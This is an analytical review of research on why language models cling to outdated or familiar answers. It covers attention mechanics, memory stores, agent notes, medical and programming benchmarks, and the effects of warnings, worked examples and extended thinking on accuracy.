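*When Context Changes* explains the competition with a simplified model that has one layer of attention. The probability of answering with a value equals the attention weight on that value, and each weight is proportional to *e* raised to the value's attention score. If there are *k* old values with the same score and the current value's score is higher by a margin *m*, then:

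probability of the current value = e^m ÷ (e^m + k)

With four old values and a margin of 1, this is 2.718 ÷ 6.718, or about 40%. Each old value gets about 15%, less than the current value, but together they get 60%. The table shows the results for different values of *k* with the margin kept at 1.

| Old values | Current value | Each old value | All old values together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 27% |
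| 4 | 40% | 15% | 60% |
| 16 | 15% | 5% | 85% |
| 64 | 4% | 1.5% | 96% |

Adding old values doesn't change the current value's own score. To keep the current value at 90%, the margin would have to rise from 3.6 with four old values to 6.4 with 64.

This explanation does not account for mistakes made at temperature zero, the setting used in most of the experiments, where a model always chooses the most likely next token. The simplified model instead picks its answer at random according to the weights. In every row with more than one old value, the current value is still the most likely single answer, so a model that always chose the most likely answer would never make a mistake, however many old values there were.

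If the old values have different scores, more revisions cause more errors even without any randomness in the choice of answer. Suppose that each old value has a 10% chance of scoring higher than the current value, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, with four old values and 57% with eight.

Measurements from one of Pythia's heads fit this version. When the model gave an old value, the strongest old value's attention score was on average 0.26 higher than the current value's, so it received about 1.3 times as much weight. The head gave the current value 40% of its attention in these failures and 75% in correct answers. But the real model has 144 heads in 12 layers, so one head doesn't determine the answer.

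A more recent position also doesn't guarantee a higher score. Many models mark position by rotating each token's numbers by an angle that depends on its position in the text, so the match between two positions can rise and fall with distance like a wave. The paper gives an example with a single wave that repeats every ten positions. When the current value is one position back and the old value is five back, the current value is favoured by about 6 to 1. If both are five positions further back, the old value is favoured by the same ratio. Real models combine many such waves and can learn to track order in other ways, so they don't necessarily behave like this.

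### Redirecting attention

If the model answers with an old value because that value gets too much attention, reducing that attention should correct the answer. The researchers wrote a program that finds the current and old values in a dialogue. In selected attention heads, it adds a number *b* to the current value's scores and subtracts *b* from the old values' scores just before the model answers. This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by e^(2b). In the example with four old values, *b* = 1 would raise the current value's share from 40% to 83%.

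The program chose *b* separately for each dialogue in five of the seven models, and *b* was fixed in the other two. The table gives accuracy in percent on 960 of the preference dialogues. The last column gives accuracy when the program wrote the current value into the conversation before the question.

| Model | Unaided | Attention redirected | Written reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
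| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed *b*) | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed *b*) | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 |

In the first five models, the method corrected about 90% of the old-value errors and preserved at least 98% of the already correct answers. Using randomly chosen heads didn't improve accuracy on average, and reversing the direction reduced it. This is good evidence that attention influences which value these models choose, including the Llama model, where attention had barely differed between failures and successes.

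Redirecting attention this way isn't yet a practical remedy. The program has to identify the current value before it can direct attention to it, so it could answer the question without the model. It relies on fixed phrases and a known list of values, and the researchers selected the heads using labelled dialogues with the same phrases and values as the test. It also needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have. Half of the test dialogues contained the ambiguous "still thinking about" remark, so some of the errors it corrected were reasonable readings of what the user wanted.

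### Old mentions that keep their influence

*Lost with a Map* studied revisions in more natural conversations about hotels, trains, restaurants and similar services. It tested eight open models, which had to turn the conversation into a database search. After a user changed a detail, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the place where the old value first appeared and measured how much its preference between the old and new values changed.

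Hiding the mention of a value had less than half as much effect when the value had been replaced as when it was still current. So the models took account of the revision, but the old mention still influenced them. At the moment of the update, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four of them showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old one.

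In searches where a model had used an outdated value, hiding the old mention corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) in Qwen-7B and 47 of 121 (39%) in Llama-8B. Hiding unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%. The old mention therefore caused many of these errors, but more than half of Llama-8B's remained when it was hidden.

Probes could barely distinguish the current value from the other one in the booking dialogues, though they usually could in the preference dialogues of *When Context Changes*. The difference may come from when the model was probed. In the preference dialogues, the question had already named the variable, but in the booking dialogues the model was about to start its search and hadn't yet chosen which detail to write. In a related test without revisions, probes identified a value 18% to 31% of the time at that point, but 62% to 94% once the model had written the detail's name,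 so a model may retrieve a value only when it needs it.

### Memory stores that keep every version

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often using tools. The record of its work can become too long for its context, so developers often give it a separate memory store. The agent can then also give an outdated answer because it failed to save an update or to retrieve it later.

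*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) measured the effect with questions about facts that had changed during long conversations. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly when it had the whole conversation, but 77% when it had only its own limited notes. If the notes leave out an update, the model can read them correctly and still give the old value, so these errors are better evidence of how well it keeps notes than of how well it uses a stated fact.

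*STALE* (2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which something they were told earlier no longer holds. A model must recognise the change, reject questions that assume the old information is still true, and adjust its later advice. The best model scored 55.2% overall. Models often retrieved the new information without acting on it.

Search can favor an outdated fact before the model reads anything. Many memory stores retrieve the notes worded most like the question. If one note says that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one says TotalEnergies, both match a question about his current team about equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. A similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of 468 questions.

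Old versions of a fact can lower a model's accuracy even when the current version comes first. Murshed compared two memory systems that returned the same first note for each question, and that note was current for 99% of the questions. One system had deleted the old versions, while the other returned them further down. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly when the old versions were deleted and 32.7% when they were returned.

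This apparent old-value error occurred with undated notes, and nothing else in the text identified the current version. A reader might reasonably assume that the last note was the newest, but the newest came first. Order affected Qwen in a related comparison, where re-sorting search results by date lowered its accuracy by 22.9 points with the newest note first and raised it by 13.9 points with the newest last. The model could use the update when each note showed its year, reaching 98.3% accuracy with both systems.

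A memory system can also record which facts are outdated without using that information in its searches. Murshed found that Graphiti, a memory system for agents, had correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid. Its standard search did not use these marks, and it ranked a current fact first for 35% of the questions. When Murshed changed the search to rank valid facts first, this rose to 83%.

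### Notes passed from one agent to another

An agent can also hand part of its work to a second agent along with its notes, some of which may be out of date. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested what happens when the second agent has all the evidence it needs to check the notes. In one example, it sees grocery purchases of $40 and $30 and restaurant bills of $50, $25 and $40, and has to say which category is higher. The groceries come to $70 and the restaurants to $115. Dining is higher in a correct note, but groceries are higher in an outdated note written before the later restaurant bills arrived.

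Small Qwen3 models received the evidence, one correct note and up to 32 copies of the outdated note. With 32 copies, the model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 19 points lower than with the evidence alone. The models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 13 to 20 points higher, so they benefited from the correct note despite the repetitions. The model with 0.6 billion parameters scored about the same either way.

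Thirty-two copies of one note are unlikely in practice, but their position also mattered. The outdated copies came last, so they could have looked like the first agent's latest conclusion. When they came first, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 14 points higher than with the evidence alone. Its errors may therefore come from treating whatever comes last as current, which could also explain Qwen's answers to the undated notes.

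The larger models were much less reliable without the correct note. When the 8-billion-parameter model had the evidence and only outdated notes, its accuracy fell from 84% to 6%. It could still have added up the bills, but it repeated the outdated conclusion in 94% of its answers. Its earlier success therefore depended on having a correct note alongside the outdated one, rather than on checking either against the evidence. None of these runs used extended thinking. In a small check with extended thinking on, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did no better when it had both kinds of note, but the researchers didn't report the same check for the larger models.

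## Tests in medicine and programming

The agents that compared grocery and restaurant bills were doing a made-up task, but doctors and programmers already use models for real work. Much of that work involves familiar cases with one important difference. A patient may have nearly all the signs of one illness and a single detail that points to another. A new version of a software library may work like the old one except for a few functions.

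### A refusal that the parents never gave

In a classic medical ethics problem, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, and the usual advice is to override the refusal. For a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025, Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang changed the case so that the parents had already agreed to the transfusion. According to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where Nadkarni and Klang work, many of the models tested still recommended overriding the parents. Some also answered "mother" to the surgeon riddle when the text named the father as the surgeon.

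We can't tell from "many" and "some" how common these errors are, but the advice about the transfusion is clearly a template answer, because there is no refusal to override. A doctor who had just spoken to the parents would notice the mistake at once. A wrong diagnosis is harder to spot, because a doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis may not know the right answer.

### One changed clue in the patient's history

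*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models change a diagnosis when the decisive clue changes. The benchmark takes its name from the Einstellung effect.

1. They took 226,814 cases from DDXPlus, a public collection of computer-generated patients, and kept those in which the correct diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally likely.
2. A language model turned each patient's list of symptoms into a first-person account, the *control case*.
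3. A language model found the detail that favoured the correct diagnosis and replaced it with one that favoured the rival. The result is the *trap case*.
4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each pair, which stayed in the set if at least two of them agreed that the trap case pointed to the rival diagnosis.

This produced 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain and is short of breath. His heart is racing, his blood oxygen is low, and someone in his family has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the control case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another. In the trap case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs. The correct diagnosis is then a pulmonary embolism, in which a clot blocks an artery in the lung. The model in this example diagnosed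 a collapsed lung in both cases.

Chen and colleagues measure this kind of error with the *bias trap rate*:

bias trap rate = pairs with the control right and the original diagnosis repeated in the trap case ÷ pairs with the control right

The table gives results, in percent, for seven of the 17 models and agents. The last three columns cover only the pairs whose control case the model solved. The fourth column is the bias trap rate, and the third and fifth can be calculated from the published scores.

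| Model | Control cases right | Trap case: right diagnosis | Trap case: original diagnosis | Trap case: another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 29 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 20 | 61 | 19 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45 | 16 | 66 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 29 | 43 | 28 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 29 | 43 | 27 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15 | 21 | 37 | 42 |

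Every model was prompted to reason step by step, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always use extended thinking. Even so, every model in the table failed at least 70% of the trap cases for which it had solved the control.

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models have stronger priors and are therefore easier to trap, but the evidence for this in their table is weak. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B were equally likely to solve a trap case after solving its control. GPT-5 has a higher trap rate because its wrong answers more often repeated the original diagnosis instead of naming a third disease, though naming a third disease would be no better for the patient. Chen and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between size and robustness across all the models.

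The choice of cases also makes the trap rate hard to interpret. The control cases are near ties between two diseases, which may be why even the best models solved only 54% of them. A model that ignored the changed clue and leaned slightly towards one disease could solve the control and then fall into the trap. A high trap rate therefore shows that a model gave the decisive clue too little weight, but not that it strongly expected the wrong answer. Memorising a particular text is unlikely to be the cause, because a language model wrote the accounts for this test.

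The clues are also less decisive than the word "father" in the surgeon riddle. A past clot makes an embolism more likely but doesn't rule out a collapsed lung, especially in a smoker with a family history of collapsed lungs. A careful doctor would consider both and order a scan, but the test counts only one diagnosis as right. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% of them valid. They judged the diagnoses instead of making their own, so there is no physician score to compare with the models' scores.

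### Clues that models mention and then dismiss

To find out how the errors arose, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failures of three models, including its own, into three types. Human experts checked a sample.

- In *blindness*, the written reasoning never mentions the key evidence. This was the case in just over 35% of GPT-5's errors.
- In *underthinking*, which made up 43%, the model mentions the evidence but settles on the more familiar diagnosis without testing it properly.
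- In *overthinking*, the remaining 22%, the model explains the evidence away, for example by inventing a mechanism that makes it fit the wrong diagnosis.

(The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the cases in which GPT-5 mentioned the evidence. But the three figures add up to about 100%, so they are probably shares of all its errors.)

On this reading, GPT-5 wrote about the key evidence in nearly two thirds of its errors, so a failure to notice the evidence can't explain most of them. This fits weak contextual integration, as did Jang and colleagues' result for altered puzzles. The share of errors in which GPT-5 missed the evidence could be even lower than 35%, because OpenAI doesn't show the model's full chain of thought, which may mention evidence that the visible answer leaves out.

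Chen and colleagues also built a program around Qwen3-32B that lists the patient's facts, looks up evidence that separates the candidate diagnoses, and checks which expected signs are missing. The program, which drew on 853 training cases from the same source, doubled the share of pairs with both diagnoses right, from 12% to 24%. But it also solved 69% of the control cases, compared with 40% for the model alone. Among pairs whose control case was solved, the share with the trap case also solved rose only from 29% to 35%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better diagnosis in general rather than from greater attention to the changed clue.

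### Questions that physicians also found hard

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested physicians as well as language models. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, in which a familiar cue suggests a wrong answer. In one, a patient takes an anti-clotting drug, which medical texts often link to brain bleeds, but the patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. On a question about a patient without a brain, GPT-4o suspected a bleed because a recording of the patient's brain waves was abnormal.

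Other questions test whether the model waits when it should. About half include the option of seeking more information. In some, a lab value just crosses the usual treatment threshold, but the patient's circumstances make that threshold irrelevant.

Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50% each, and o1 with 48%. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 used extended thinking. Newer models have since replaced all four. Some medical models scored close to zero, but they tended to give off-topic answers, so their scores are a poor measure of their medical knowledge.

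At least three of the five physicians chose a wrong answer on 20 of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on these questions, and the physicians averaged 36%. On the other 80, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 52% and the physicians 73%. These scores show that the model's errors were largely different from the physicians'. They don't show that the model is better at hard questions, because picking out the questions that physicians missed automatically lowers the physicians' score. On some of the 20 questions, DeepSeek-R1 followed a condition in the text that most of the physicians had overlooked.

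Kim and colleagues didn't pair each question with an ordinary version, so we can't calculate how much the misleading cues lowered the models' accuracy. Some errors also involve invented facts. On a question about blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 answered that the pressure should be measured again and that special cuffs can do this on the forehead. No such cuffs exist. Rechecking a doubtful reading is a familiar response that doesn't fit this patient, but the false claim about the cuffs is a separate mistake.

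Kim and colleagues designed these questions to expose weaknesses, and they acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such questions in practice. A model that scores 52% on them may therefore do much better with ordinary patients.

### When the right option is missing

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues changed the answer options but not the patient descriptions. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. The table shows how many of the 68 questions each model got right.

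| Model | Extended thinking | Original options | Correct option replaced | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | No | 58 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 55 | 29 | 26 |

(These are the counts from the article's table. Its text assigns three of the drops to the wrong models, and its margins of error fit a set of 74 questions rather than 68.)

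The two models with extended thinking lost the least. GPT-4o lost at least 43% of the questions it had solved, and Llama 3.3 70B at least 47%.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons about the patient should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. But an ordinary multiple-choice question only requires the model to find the best option on the list, while the altered version requires it to decide that even the best remaining option isn't good enough. Doctors might also accept a second-best treatment when the best one is missing, but no physicians took this test, so we don't know how many would.

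Under this design, models also cannot give the familiar correct answer, so none of these errors is a template answer like those given to the surgeon riddle. The drops show that high scores on medical exams depend partly on recognising the right option when it is listed, but they are weaker evidence that models overlook facts about a patient.

All these medical tests used written cases, and no doctor used the answers to treat a patient. They identify mistakes that could harm someone, but they don't measure how often models make those mistakes in a clinic, where a doctor can ask further questions, order tests or reject the advice.

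### Familiar symbols with new meanings

In programming, researchers can state a new rule exactly and let a computer work out the right answer. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. Each prompt contains a short program in a simplified form of the language C, along with formal rules for what every symbol does. The model must give the final values of the variables.

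In one version of the test, the rules swap the meanings of familiar symbols. The plus sign subtracts, the minus sign adds, and "<" means "greater than". Suppose *n* starts at 1 and a loop runs *n = n + 1* while *n < 5*. Under the swapped rules, the loop runs only while *n* is greater than 5, so it never starts and *n* stays at 1. A model that applied the usual rules would answer 5.

Another version keeps the usual operations but replaces their symbols with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script. It works much like a reworded control, because the model has to follow the stated rules but has no familiar meaning to set aside.

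The table shows accuracy in percent on 162 short programs adapted from programming exercises. The two models without extended thinking were instructed to reason step by step.

| Model | Extended thinking | Usual meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 98 | 86 | 7 |
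| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 95 | 77 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 77 | 48 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 65 | 27 | 3 |

QwQ-32B solved 86% of the programs when it had to look up every symbol, but only 7% when the symbols were familiar and meant something else. It could therefore follow written rules, but usually not when they contradicted what it had learned about plus and minus. The accuracies don't show how many wrong answers came from reading the symbols in the usual way, but the gap between the last two columns is hard to explain otherwise.

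Misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain it either. Thimmaiah and colleagues first asked the models to match each rule with one of five plain-English descriptions. Most models scored close to 100%, even for the swapped rules.

The scores also depended on the notation used to write the rules. The table shows results for one formal notation. In a second notation for the same language, QwQ-32B's score on programs with swapped meanings rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. A single score therefore can't show how well a model follows new rules in general.

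Step-by-step reasoning helped with everything except the swapped meanings. Without it, Llama 3.3 70B solved 25% of the programs with the usual meanings, 12% with unfamiliar symbols and 5% with swapped meanings. With it, the first two figures rose to 77% and 48%, but the last fell to 2%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no mistakes on the short programs, but its accuracy fell on much longer, computer-generated ones. It solved 69% of those with the usual meanings, 47% with unfamiliar symbols and 39% with swapped ones. Most of the drop from 69% to 39% also occurs with unfamiliar symbols, so habit explains only part of it. The rest may come from having to apply unusual rules many times, or from longer text, since the rare letters roughly double the number of tokens in the programs.

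### Old calls to changed libraries

Few programmers will ever work in a language where plus means minus, but the functions in software libraries change often. A library's *API* is the set of functions it offers and the rules for calling them. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 API changes from Python libraries, all released after December 2023. Of these, 45 replaced an old function with another, 128 modified an existing function, and 97 added a new one. In one replacement, SciPy dropped its *histogram* function in favor of NumPy's.

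In the prompt, the researchers described each change to a function and asked for a short program that used the updated version. They tested eleven models from four families: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, GPT-4o mini and small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Only the last group has extended thinking, and newer models have replaced all of them.

When the prompt gave only a brief description of the change, 74.64% of the programs used the updated function at least in part, and 42.55% of those ran without an error. Multiplying these averages suggests that about 32% of all the programs did both. When the prompt also contained the full documentation, the share that ran rose to 66.36%.

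Ashik and colleagues attribute much of this to outdated patterns that persist in the models. Some programs did call the old function even though the prompt described its replacement, but old calls made up only 16.4% of the cases in which a program failed to adopt the change. In 42.1% of these cases, the program left out the updated function altogether, and other programs called functions that don't exist. If the share of old calls is the same for the prompts with a brief description, only about 4% of all the programs called an old function. The 97 additions lower this share, because a new function has no earlier version to call.

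Programs that did use the updated function often failed because they used it incorrectly. Wrong parameters (the values a program passes to a function) accounted for 26.6% of these failures. This mistake can come from remembering the old version, but programmers also make it when a function is new to them. Asking the models to reason first or to check their own code raised the share of programs that ran by about 11 percentage points.

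*NovelAPIBench* (2026) also found that models need more than the right documentation. Further training helped a model use functions that weren't in that training, but mainly when the prompt included information about them. For changed functions, the paper recommends a full list of parameters, because an example of working code may not show what changed.

A call to a function that no longer exists usually stops the program with an error, so the programmer finds out. A function that keeps its name but returns something different can be more dangerous, because the old call may still run and give a wrong result. Such errors are the closest real counterpart to a plus sign that subtracts, but Ashik and colleagues' second measure can miss them because it records only whether a program runs.

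## Experiments with warnings, examples and more thinking

Fuller documentation helped the models in Ashik and colleagues' tests write programs that ran, so part of their trouble was missing information. Attempts to prevent template answers can likewise help explain why models give them. If a model only needs to be told that it can take odd wording literally, a warning should be enough. If it answers too hastily, more thinking should help. These inferences are loose because one remedy can work for several reasons, but a remedy that fails can rule out an explanation.

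### Guaranteeing that the wording is correct

Yan and colleagues tested a warning on all the models in RoR-Bench. Before each problem, they assured the model that the problem contained no mistakes and told it to follow the literal meaning. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Classics | Classics with warning | Altered versions | Altered versions with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
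| OpenAI o1 | 86.08 | 86.21 | 29.87 | 41.01 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.89 | 78.99 | 26.59 | 37.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.46 | 86.08 | 22.66 | 26.33 |
| GPT-4o | 72.91 | 68.48 | 21.26 | 27.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.90 | 44.43 | 20.89 | 31.89 |
| Hunyuan Turbo-S | 86.08 | 86.58 | 19.36 | 17.34 |

Across all the models, the warning raised accuracy on the altered problems by about five points and lowered it on the classics by about three.

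Gemini 2.0 Pro lost far more than that on the classics because it interpreted their wording too strictly. In one classic, a stranger proposes a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. She pays 3 yuan if both show heads and 1 yuan if both show tails, and otherwise she receives 2 yuan. The question is whether the game is fair. It is unfair because if she shows heads three times in eight, her opponent loses an average of 1/8 yuan per round whatever he does. With the warning, Gemini replied that the answer depended on the definition of "fair", so the question had no answer.

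The warning cut Gemini's paired gap from 61 points to about 12.5, but more than three quarters of that reduction came from lower scores on the classic problems. The average of a model's two scores is a better measure of the warning's effect. It fell from 51 to 38 for Gemini and rose from 58 to 64 for o1.

These results count against the typing-error objection, which holds that models give template answers because they think the writer made a mistake. The earlier calculation showed that even an imperfect guarantee that the wording is correct should make the literal reading much more likely, so models that reasoned this way should have stopped giving most of their template answers. But the warning recovered only about 20% of the accuracy that o1 had lost on the altered problems, and 6% of what DeepSeek-R1 had lost. Even these gains may not come from trusting the wording, since telling a model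 to read literally also suggests that the problem contains a trick.

A defender of the objection could reply that the models discounted the guarantee because people who misremember a riddle are often sure they have it right. But a model that keeps the classic reading whatever the writer says about the wording isn't using the evidence about what the writer meant.

Jang and colleagues got a similar result with harder mathematics. They added one of three hints, each stating that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model must follow the instructions. Without a hint, Qwen3-32B with extended thinking solved 29.6% of the altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 72.8% of the originals. With a hint, it solved between 36.0% and 42.6% of the altered problems, and its accuracy on the originals changed by no more than three points in either direction. Even the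 best hint closed less than a third of the gap between altered and original problems. With only 34 altered AIME problems, the differences between the hints are too small to interpret.

On RoR-Bench's altered pictures, the warning raised GPT-4.5's accuracy from 17.89% to 40.70%. The model could evidently see many of the changed details but hadn't relied on them. But its accuracy on the unaltered pictures fell from 91.23% to 77.19%. Across all models, the average gain on altered pictures was less than four percentage points.

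### Showing the classic problem, or other altered ones

A stronger hint is to show the model the classic problem and its solution just before the altered version. A writer who has just stated the classic problem correctly is unlikely to mistype it a moment later, so the change looks deliberate. The model can also compare the two texts. Yan and colleagues tried this, and in a separate test they showed the model five other altered problems with their solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent on the altered problems.

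| Model | Unaided | Classic shown | Classic shown, with warning | Five other altered problems shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 29.87 | 38.23 | 49.37 | 43.89 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 26.59 | 32.66 | 41.27 | 38.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.83 | 29.49 | 38.48 | 38.10 |
| o3-mini | 24.94 | 35.70 | 38.10 | 36.96 |
| GPT-4o | 21.26 | 23.80 | 31.39 | 31.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.66 | 28.35 | 28.99 | 27.84 |

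For the nine models that the main text of the paper reports, showing the classic added 5.16 points on average and showing five altered problems added 10.33. Those nine include most of the strongest models. Averaged over every model tested, the gains were only 2.72 and 5.99 points. (One row in the full table repeats another model's results, but leaving it out changes these averages by less than a quarter of a point.)

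The small gain from showing the model the classic problem is further evidence against the typing-error objection. But the example may also have done some harm, because it puts the familiar solution into the context, where the model can copy it. The 5.16-point gain may therefore understate how much the comparison helped.

One of the paper's examples is weaker evidence against o1 than it looks. Four people, who take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross a river, must all get across within 17 minutes using a single swimming ring that carries two at a time. In the classic version, someone has to keep bringing the ring back. In the altered version, three of the four can swim, so the two slowest people can share the ring while the others swim beside them, and everyone crosses in 10 minutes. Even after seeing the classic and its solution, o1 still had people carry the ring back. Those return trips were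 unnecessary, but the altered question, like the classic, asks only for a way to cross within 17 minutes, and the classic plan takes exactly 17.

The five altered problems were unrelated to the one being asked, so they could only show what kind of question to expect, not supply the answer. One example added 3.82 points and five added 10.33, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the model's expectations. But Yan and colleagues don't report how the examples affected the classics, and a model that had merely learned to expect a trick would also improve on a set in which every problem has one.

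### Problems that have no solution

The same uncertainty affects the largest gains in the study. Thirty-two of the altered text problems have no solution. The benchmark also includes an unanswerable question about which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows on a windy day. Without help, no model recognised more than 13.75% of the unsolvable text problems. Yan and colleagues then added the warning, an example of a different unsolvable problem, or both. The table gives the results in percent.

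| Model | Unaided | Warning | Example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 13.13 | 30.63 | 25.63 | 58.13 |
| GPT-4o | 5.63 | 16.25 | 11.25 | 46.88 |
| OpenAI o1 | 13.75 | 26.88 | 30.00 | 41.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.13 | 8.75 | 9.38 | 11.25 |

Together, the warning and the example added 27.32 points on average for the nine selected models and 17.53 points for all models. GPT-4o gained about 11 points from the warning alone and 6 from the example alone, but 41 from both. It could therefore explain why many of these problems can't be solved, but apparently assumed by default that an exercise has an answer, a stale prior that is reasonable to learn from textbooks.

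A model that replied "no solution" to everything would score 100% on this test. The researchers don't report giving the same warning and example before solvable problems, which would be needed to rule out that shortcut. DeepSeek-R1's result is easier to interpret, because even with the warning and example it said that a problem was unsolvable only 11% of the time.

### Longer instructions

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote a much longer prompt for their altered puzzles. It tells the model to read the problem twice, list what is given, solve it step by step and check the answer against the question. It also forbids memorised solutions, outside knowledge and "standard" interpretations that aren't in the text. If information is missing, the model may say so instead of guessing.

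All five open models improved, each answering 7 to 15 more of the 149 puzzles correctly. Llama improved the least, from 30.9% to 35.6%, and InternLM the most, from 26.8% to 36.9%. The paper also mentions an improvement of about 10% for the commercial models, without a breakdown.

These gains may be somewhat inflated. The researchers developed the prompt by looking for errors on benchmark problems and adding a rule against each kind, and they don't report its effect on new puzzles or on the classics. The prompt also changes many things at once, so we can't tell which of them caused the improvement. A ban on memorised solutions, for instance, helps only if the model can detect when it is using one.

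Telling a model how to reason may help less than giving it information about the problem. *TOPOBENCH* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) studied grid puzzles, such as joining numbered islands with bridges. These aren't altered classics, but models make a familiar mistake on them by committing early to a wrong path. Inserting such a commitment into a partly correct solution lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Prompts that encouraged planning and backtracking brought no meaningful improvement. On the hardest bridge puzzles, accuracy rose by about 10% when a separate program kept track of the board and gave the model the remaining constraints. The large models in Ahmed and colleagues' study of outdated documents also improved most when the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying. For an altered riddle, the equivalent would be to point out the changed fact, which requires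 the person writing the prompt to have already noticed it.

### Why the evidence on extended thinking conflicts

Several studies compare models that use extended thinking with models that don't, and their results seem to conflict. Malek and colleagues found that thinking models did better on their trivialised puzzles. In the study by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed. But o3 is also newer than GPT-4o and differs from it in other ways, so comparisons like this can't separate the effect of thinking from general progress.

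The clearest comparisons test the same model with thinking on and off, as Yan and colleagues, Jang and colleagues, and Tang did. For Jang and colleagues' test, ReasoningTrap, the table uses the 80 altered puzzles. Accuracy is in percent.

| Test and date | Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoR-Bench, April 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.4 | 23.8 | +2.4 |
| RoR-Bench, April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.8 | 25.1 | −1.8 |
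| ReasoningTrap, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | −20.5 |
| ReasoningTrap, May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | −0.3 |
| ReasoningTrap, May 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | −30.5 |
| ReasoningTrap, May 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | −26.6 |
| BrainBench, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 70.7 | 74.0 | +3.3 |
| BrainBench, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3 | 80.3 | +3.0 |

The kind of problem clearly matters, because thinking lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 20 points on ReasoningTrap but barely lowered it on RoR-Bench. One possible reason is that its RoR-Bench score was already low, since it failed nearly three quarters of the altered problems without thinking. On ReasoningTrap, its answers without thinking were usually right. Those puzzles have very simple solutions, and some include an instruction to find the simplest valid one, so further thinking can easily lead a model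 away from the right answer.

The effect of thinking also varies by model. On the same puzzles, it lowered both Qwen3 models' scores by more than 25 points but made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's. However, the puzzles come from only ten basic ideas, so a model that mishandles one classic puzzle may get several items wrong.

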